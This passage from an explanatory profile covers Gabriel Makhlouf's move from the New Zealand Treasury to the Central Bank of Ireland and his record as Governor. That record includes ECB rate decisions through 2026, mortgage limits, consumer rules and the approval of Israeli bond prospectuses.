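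Global Government Forum noted that the report does not mention Makhlouf. Bestwick's terms of reference excluded Makhlouf's response to the leak, which Ombler had already covered, and neither inquiry examined his part in the decisions that led to the fault. But he had run the Treasury throughout the period, so the criticism of its executives applies to the team he led. The leak was also the second time in 18 months that an undetected technical error had embarrassed Robertson, after one in the child poverty estimates. Makhlouf's successor, Caralee McLiesh, put one of her executives in charge of budget security and planned full tests of the copied website before budget day.

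### The reaction in Ireland

In June the Irish Labour Party, then in opposition, asked the government to put the appointment on hold until Ombler reported. The finance minister, Paschal Donohoe, declined to comment on the investigation. He said the government could reverse its decision only for "very, very grave misconduct", according to RNZ's *Ireland pledges utter integrity at central bank amid Makhlouf inquiry*. After the findings came out, Labour's finance spokeswoman, Joan Burton, called on Donohoe to address them in the Dáil, the lower house of parliament.

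Makhlouf wrote to Donohoe on 15 July, and the Department of Finance published the letter on 7 August. In it, he accepted Ombler's conclusions in full and said he could have described the incident "more clearly and with a different emphasis", as reported in The Irish Times' *Makhlouf says NZ controversy could have been handled ‘more clearly’*. Less than three weeks before writing it, he had disputed the critical conclusions. He may have changed his mind on reflection, but he also had reason to reassure his new employer.

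In late July, The Irish Times' *ECB raised concerns over new Central Bank of Ireland boss* reported that leading ECB officials had contacted senior Irish government figures about the appointment. Their concerns reportedly included the New Zealand affair, Makhlouf's British passport at a time of tension over Brexit, and the fact that he was not an economist. He had a degree in economics but had spent his career in administration and policy, while the previous two governors, Lane and Patrick Honohan, were both economists. A senior ECB official also said there was surprise in Frankfurt that the Irish government had passed over Donnery, who had narrowly missed a top job in European banking supervision.

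These accounts came from unnamed sources. People in Dublin resented the intervention. The ECB said publicly that it played no part in appointing national governors. Its president, Draghi (2019), repeated this to an Irish member of the European Parliament in September and added that the Governing Council had welcomed Makhlouf. Neither statement rules out private complaints, because officials can object to a decision they have no part in making.

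The Irish Times' *Two Central Bank ex-chiefs raise concerns over appointment of new governor* reported that the two former governors, Lane and Honohan, had also spoken privately to the government. Lane had not opposed the appointment but had discussed how to manage the controversy. Honohan's specific concerns are not known. One source argued that a candidate with more direct experience of the euro area would have been an alternative.

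Labour's leader, Brendan Howlin, asked for the appointment to be re-examined, arguing that Ireland was entitled to expect more of a Governor than "the mere absence of deliberate wrong doing". The government answered that Makhlouf had won an international competition and that the investigation had found him honest and politically neutral. This did not really address Howlin's point, which was about competence. The panel had chosen Makhlouf before the leak, so its recommendation could not reflect how he handled it.

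In any case, the law made it very difficult to reverse the appointment. The President had already appointed Makhlouf, and Irish law protects a Governor from removal so that politicians cannot punish the central bank for unwelcome decisions. One senior government source called the bar for removal "ridiculously high", according to Beat 102-103's *Government rejects calls to re-examine appointment of Central Bank governor*. Makhlouf's public statements were poor, but an official inquiry had found them honest, and they fell far short of "very, very grave misconduct".

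Makhlouf took office on 1 September. In a broadcast interview that week he called the three critical findings "legitimate" and said he had learned the importance of "taking a bit of time in communicating with the media", according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank chief Makhlouf ‘learned’ from NZ budget leak scandal*.

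## What has he done as Governor of the Central Bank of Ireland and on the ECB Governing Council?

As Governor, Makhlouf helps set interest rates for the euro area and heads the body that regulates Ireland's financial system. He has usually favoured changing rates in small steps and waiting for more data. Under him, the Central Bank has loosened its mortgage limits, rewritten its consumer rules and begun to simplify its regulation.

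### The Governor's powers

Makhlouf chairs the Central Bank Commission, which oversees the bank's domestic work. It has ten members: the Governor, two deputy governors, the top official at the Department of Finance, and six outside members. In 2026 the outside members included a former trade union leader, a professor of securities law and a former Intel executive, according to the Central Bank of Ireland.

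In Ireland, the bank mainly supervises financial firms, protects their customers, and tries to keep the financial system able to lend and make payments in a crisis. It can investigate and fine firms and their managers, subject to the courts. In 2026, for example, the High Court gave judgment on its investigation of a fund manager.

Irish law gives the bank's duties in the euro system to the Governor personally, so the Commission has no say over interest rates. The EU treaties forbid him to take instructions on those duties from the Irish government or anyone else. One of his deputies, Vasileios Madouros, is his alternate on the ECB Governing Council. Makhlouf also sits on the European Systemic Risk Board, which looks for threats to the EU's financial system, and is Ireland's alternate governor at the International Monetary Fund, according to the Government of Ireland.

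### How the Governing Council votes

The Council consists of the six members of the ECB's Executive Board and, since Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, 21 national governors. The Executive Board members always have a vote. The governors share 15 votes, which rotate every month:

| Governors | Votes they share | Share of months each can vote |
|---|---|---|
| The five largest countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands) | 4 | 80 per cent |
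| The other 16, including Ireland | 11 | 69 per cent |

Makhlouf can attend and speak even when he has no vote. The Council usually tries to reach a consensus, so losing the vote for a month matters less than it might seem.

On interest rates every vote counts equally, because members are supposed to decide for the euro area as a whole. In 2025 the Council cut rates as inflation across the euro area approached the ECB's 2 per cent target. Ireland's domestic demand, on a measure that strips out much of the multinationals' activity, grew by about 5 per cent that year, according to Makhlouf (2026), in *The Central Bank’s 2025 Annual Report & Annual Performance Statement*, so a member defending Irish interests might have opposed lower rates.

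In a speech at Oxford in February 2026, Makhlouf defended central bank independence, arguing that it lets central banks set policy to suit the economy instead of the electoral timetable, and compared it to an anchor (Central Bank of Ireland, *Central Bank Independence is an anchor for stability, not a shield*, 2026). The ECB does not publish how individual members vote, so most of the evidence about his positions comes from his speeches, interviews and blog.

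### Interest rates from the pandemic to the cuts of 2025

The ECB's main policy rate is the deposit rate, which commercial banks earn on money they leave overnight with the central bank. It strongly influences what households and firms pay to borrow.

| Date | Change in the deposit rate |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | Cut from −0.4 to −0.5 per cent |
| July 2022 to September 2023 | Raised ten times, to 4 per cent |
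| June 2024 to June 2025 | Cut eight times, to 2 per cent |
| June 2026 | Raised to 2.25 per cent |
| September 2026 | Raised to 2.5 per cent |

The first of these decisions came less than two weeks after Makhlouf took office. During the pandemic the Council kept the rate at −0.5 per cent and set up a bond-buying programme to hold down borrowing costs, eventually expanding the programme to as much as €1,850 billion. Inflation then rose sharply as economies reopened and Russia invaded Ukraine, and the Council began raising rates in July 2022.

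The bond-buying later cost the central banks money. They had bought bonds with low fixed returns and paid for them by crediting commercial banks with deposits. A central bank with €100 million of bonds that pay 0.5 per cent earns €500,000 a year, but it pays out €4 million a year on the deposits once the deposit rate reaches 4 per cent. The Central Bank of Ireland lost €104.6 million in 2025. Makhlouf answered that a central bank exists to keep prices and the financial system stable, not to make a profit, and that its reserves covered the loss. This is a fair defence of the policy, but taxpayers bear some of the cost because the bank normally passes most of its profits to the state.

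When the deposit rate reached 4 per cent in September 2023, Makhlouf said that another rise was possible and that there was little chance of a cut before March, according to Mehta (2023), in *ECB’s Makhlouf*. The Council did not cut rates until June 2024. Makhlouf had argued several times against cutting rates in the months before he told an Irish parliamentary committee he was "open-minded", according to Business Post's *Dovish Central Bank boss Gabriel Makhlouf insists he’s ‘open-minded’ on interest rates*. The headline fits poorly with the story, since "dovish" normally describes someone who leans towards lower rates.

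He was just as cautious once the cuts had begun. In autumn 2024 investors saw a roughly even chance that the Council would cut rates by half a percentage point in December, twice the usual amount, because the economy was weak. Makhlouf agreed that rates no longer needed to hold the economy back, but said he would need "very powerful" data to convince him of a cut that large, according to the Irish Examiner's *ECB would need ‘powerful’ data for big rate cuts, Makhlouf says*. The Council cut by a quarter point, and he said afterwards that he favoured gradual reductions, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank governor favours gradual ECB rate cuts over ‘large moves’* (2024).

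By October 2025 the rate was 2 per cent and he thought policy was "in a good place". ECB forecasts at the time put inflation at 1.7 per cent in 2026, according to The Irish Times' *ECB will not commit to a pre-determined path on rates, says Makhlouf* (2025).

### The energy shock of 2026

War in the Middle East then pushed up energy prices, which made that forecast out of date. FXStreet's *ECB's Makhlouf* (2026) reports that on 20 March Makhlouf said he did not think the ECB had a "tightening bias", a leaning towards higher rates, but that it would act if the facts justified it. In June the Council raised rates for the first time since 2023.

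A central bank cannot make oil cheaper, so the case for raising rates depends on how far the shock spreads. Makhlouf (2026), in *No change to the policy rate*, distinguished three effects:

- **Direct effects** are higher prices for energy itself, such as petrol, electricity and heating oil.
- **Indirect effects** are higher prices for things that take energy to produce or deliver. Researchers at his bank estimated that these account for about a quarter of the rise in Irish prices after an energy shock, before any response from wages. Transport services are the most affected.
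- **Second-round effects** come when workers win higher pay to make up for higher prices, and employers raise prices again to cover it.

The direct effects can fade if energy prices stop rising, while second-round effects can keep inflation going much longer. Higher interest rates help to prevent second-round effects by slowing spending and hiring. But if wages would have stayed under control anyway, a rate rise by the Council weakens the economy for little benefit. In June, ECB staff expected the euro area to grow by only 0.8 per cent in 2026.

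In July the Council held the rate at 2.25 per cent. Inflation had dropped to 2.8 per cent in June, lower than Makhlouf's staff had expected, but energy prices were already rising again after a truce collapsed. He called the decision "prudent" because the June rate increase had not yet taken full effect and new forecasts were due in September.

By 2 September he was more worried. Inflation above 3 per cent and robust growth made him "uneasy", and he said the ECB must be willing to raise interest rates further if inflation worsened, according to The Irish Times' *ECB must be ready to raise interest rates further, argues Gabriel Makhlouf* (2026).

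On 10 September the Council raised the rate to 2.5 per cent. Its president, Christine Lagarde, called the decision unanimous and a "no-brainer", according to Continuum Economics' *ECB Hikes by 25bp to 2.5%, leaves the door open*. The increase was partly a precaution. Energy prices were 14.2 per cent higher than a year earlier, but the ECB said second-round effects had not yet appeared in the wage data, according to Central Banking's *ECB implements second 25bp hike of year* (2026).

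Makhlouf supported the rate increase but would not say what the ECB should do next, and The Irish Times' *Makhlouf stays on the fence on future rate hikes* (2026) teased him for it. In early November he said he had considered supporting another increase, to 2.75 per cent, at the late October meeting, according to The Irish Times.

The drawback of his refusal to commit in advance is that households and firms learn little about what he will do. But the events of 2026 support his approach, because anyone who had promised in October 2025 to keep rates at 2 per cent would have had to break that promise within a year.

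### Mortgage limits and bank capital

Makhlouf cannot ask for a higher interest rate on the grounds that Irish house prices are rising too fast. The Central Bank has other tools for that, mainly limits on mortgages and capital requirements for banks. Capital is the money from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses.

The mortgage limits date from 2015, after a property crash had ruined much of the Irish banking system. They restrict how much people can borrow relative to their income and to the value of the home. After a review, the bank relaxed two of them from January 2023:

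| Limit | Before | From January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First-time buyers' loan relative to income | 3.5 times | 4 times |
| Other home buyers' loan relative to income | 3.5 times | 3.5 times |
| First-time buyers' loan relative to the home's value | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Other home buyers' loan relative to the home's value | 80 per cent | 90 per cent |

A couple earning €80,000 and buying their first home could now borrow €320,000 instead of €280,000. Lenders may exceed the limits for a set share of their loans.

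The obvious objection to allowing larger loans is that Ireland has too few homes, so buyers may simply use the extra money to outbid each other. The bank argued that the old limits had become a greater burden on people trying to buy, and that the new ones would still prevent reckless lending. House prices continued to rise, but the housing shortage would have pushed them up anyway, so the rise does not show whether larger loans contributed. Makhlouf later called the mortgage rules a good example of "regulation that learns in practice" (Central Bank of Ireland, 2025).

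The bank also varies how much capital lenders must hold. It requires an extra buffer in good times and releases it in bad times, so that lenders can absorb losses without cutting off credit. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, the bank cut this buffer from 1 per cent of risk-weighted lending to zero. It then raised the requirement in stages to 1.5 per cent by June 2024.

### Consumer protection and simpler rules

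The Central Bank's largest fines in Makhlouf's first term were for lenders' mishandling of tracker mortgages, whose interest rate follows the ECB's. Irish lenders had wrongly denied about 40,000 customers a tracker or charged them the wrong rate, and some lost their homes. The investigation began before he arrived, but the bank imposed most of the fines while he was governor, including €96.7 million on AIB and its subsidiary EBS and €100.5 million on Bank of Ireland, both in 2022.

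Two new sets of rules followed. The first has applied to senior managers at banks, insurers and some investment firms since July 2024. It gives each manager a written list of responsibilities, so that the Central Bank can identify who was in charge if something goes wrong. The second is a revised Consumer Protection Code, published in March 2025 and in force a year later. It requires firms to secure their customers' interests, and updates the rules for digital services and for customers in vulnerable circumstances. In 2025 the Central Bank also took on a legal duty to safeguard access to cash.

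While adding these rules, the bank has been trying to simplify others. It published a plan to do so in 2025, and announced a review of its corporate governance requirements for 2026 to remove duplication. In June 2026 it asked the public how it should update its regulation. Makhlouf said the financial system was changing quickly and the rules had to change with it, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank seeks public’s views* (2026). He has promised to keep important protections, but it is hard to judge that promise until the bank decides which requirements to drop. The bank is also planning job cuts, after its staff grew to 2,225.

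### The budget and the dependence on Big Tech

In July 2026, as the government prepared its autumn budget, Makhlouf warned that the underlying deficit, which leaves out corporation tax receipts that may not last, could reach €25.7 billion by 2030. Ireland receives a great deal of this tax from a few American multinationals. Suppose a government collects €120 billion and spends €115 billion, so it reports a surplus of €5 billion. If €20 billion of its revenue is a windfall, it has an underlying deficit of €15 billion, and would have to borrow, cut spending or raise other taxes if the windfall disappeared.

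Economists have given this warning for years while the tax kept coming in, as ministers could point out, but each year of spending the money makes the country more dependent on it. Makhlouf can only advise, because the government and parliament decide the budget.

The bank sees a related danger in artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2025 Makhlouf described share prices as "stretched" and pointed to the risk of bad news about American technology and AI companies, according to the Central Bank of Ireland (2025). A year later the bank warned again about AI shares, and Ireland is particularly exposed because it relies on Big Tech for both tax and jobs, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank warns on AI stock risks to Ireland as Anthropic floats* (2026). Speaking about banks' own use of AI at a book launch in Dublin on 8 October 2026, Makhlouf said bank directors need enough expertise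 to judge what AI can and cannot do, and that responsibility for decisions must stay clear, but he announced no new policy, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Governor Urges Clear Accountability as Banks Weigh AI* (2026).

### Israeli bonds

The bank's most politically charged decision under Makhlouf was to approve the prospectuses for Israel's government bonds. A prospectus describes a bond and its risks to investors. Once a regulator in one EU country has approved it, the issuer can offer the bonds to the public across the EU. Israel had previously got this approval in Britain, and chose Ireland after Brexit.

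During the war in Gaza, campaigners and opposition parties demanded that the bank refuse to approve the bonds' prospectus. They argued that the bonds helped to pay for the war, and that Ireland had a duty under the Genocide Convention not to assist genocide. Makhlouf replied that EU law required the bank to approve any prospectus that was complete, consistent and comprehensible, and that approval was not an endorsement of the issuer. He said that it was for international courts to decide whether a state had committed genocide, and for governments and the EU to impose sanctions.

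He had good grounds for his view of the EU test, which concerns the document and not how the issuer uses the money. His critics mostly did not dispute that the documents met the test. They argued instead that Ireland's duties under the convention came first, a question that the wording of the prospectus rules cannot settle. In May 2025 the Dáil voted down an opposition bill to restrict the bond sales. That September, approval of Israel's new prospectus moved to Luxembourg, which ended the bank's role without resolving the legal argument.

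### A second term

On 3 March 2026 the finance minister, Simon Harris, announced that the government would nominate Makhlouf for another seven-year term, running until the end of August 2033. Makhlouf was first appointed after an international competition, but this time the government relied on a section of the Central Bank Act 1942 that lets the President reappoint a sitting Governor on the government's advice. In the government's announcement, Harris called him "eminently qualified" and credited him with reforms that had strengthened the bank, but did not name any.
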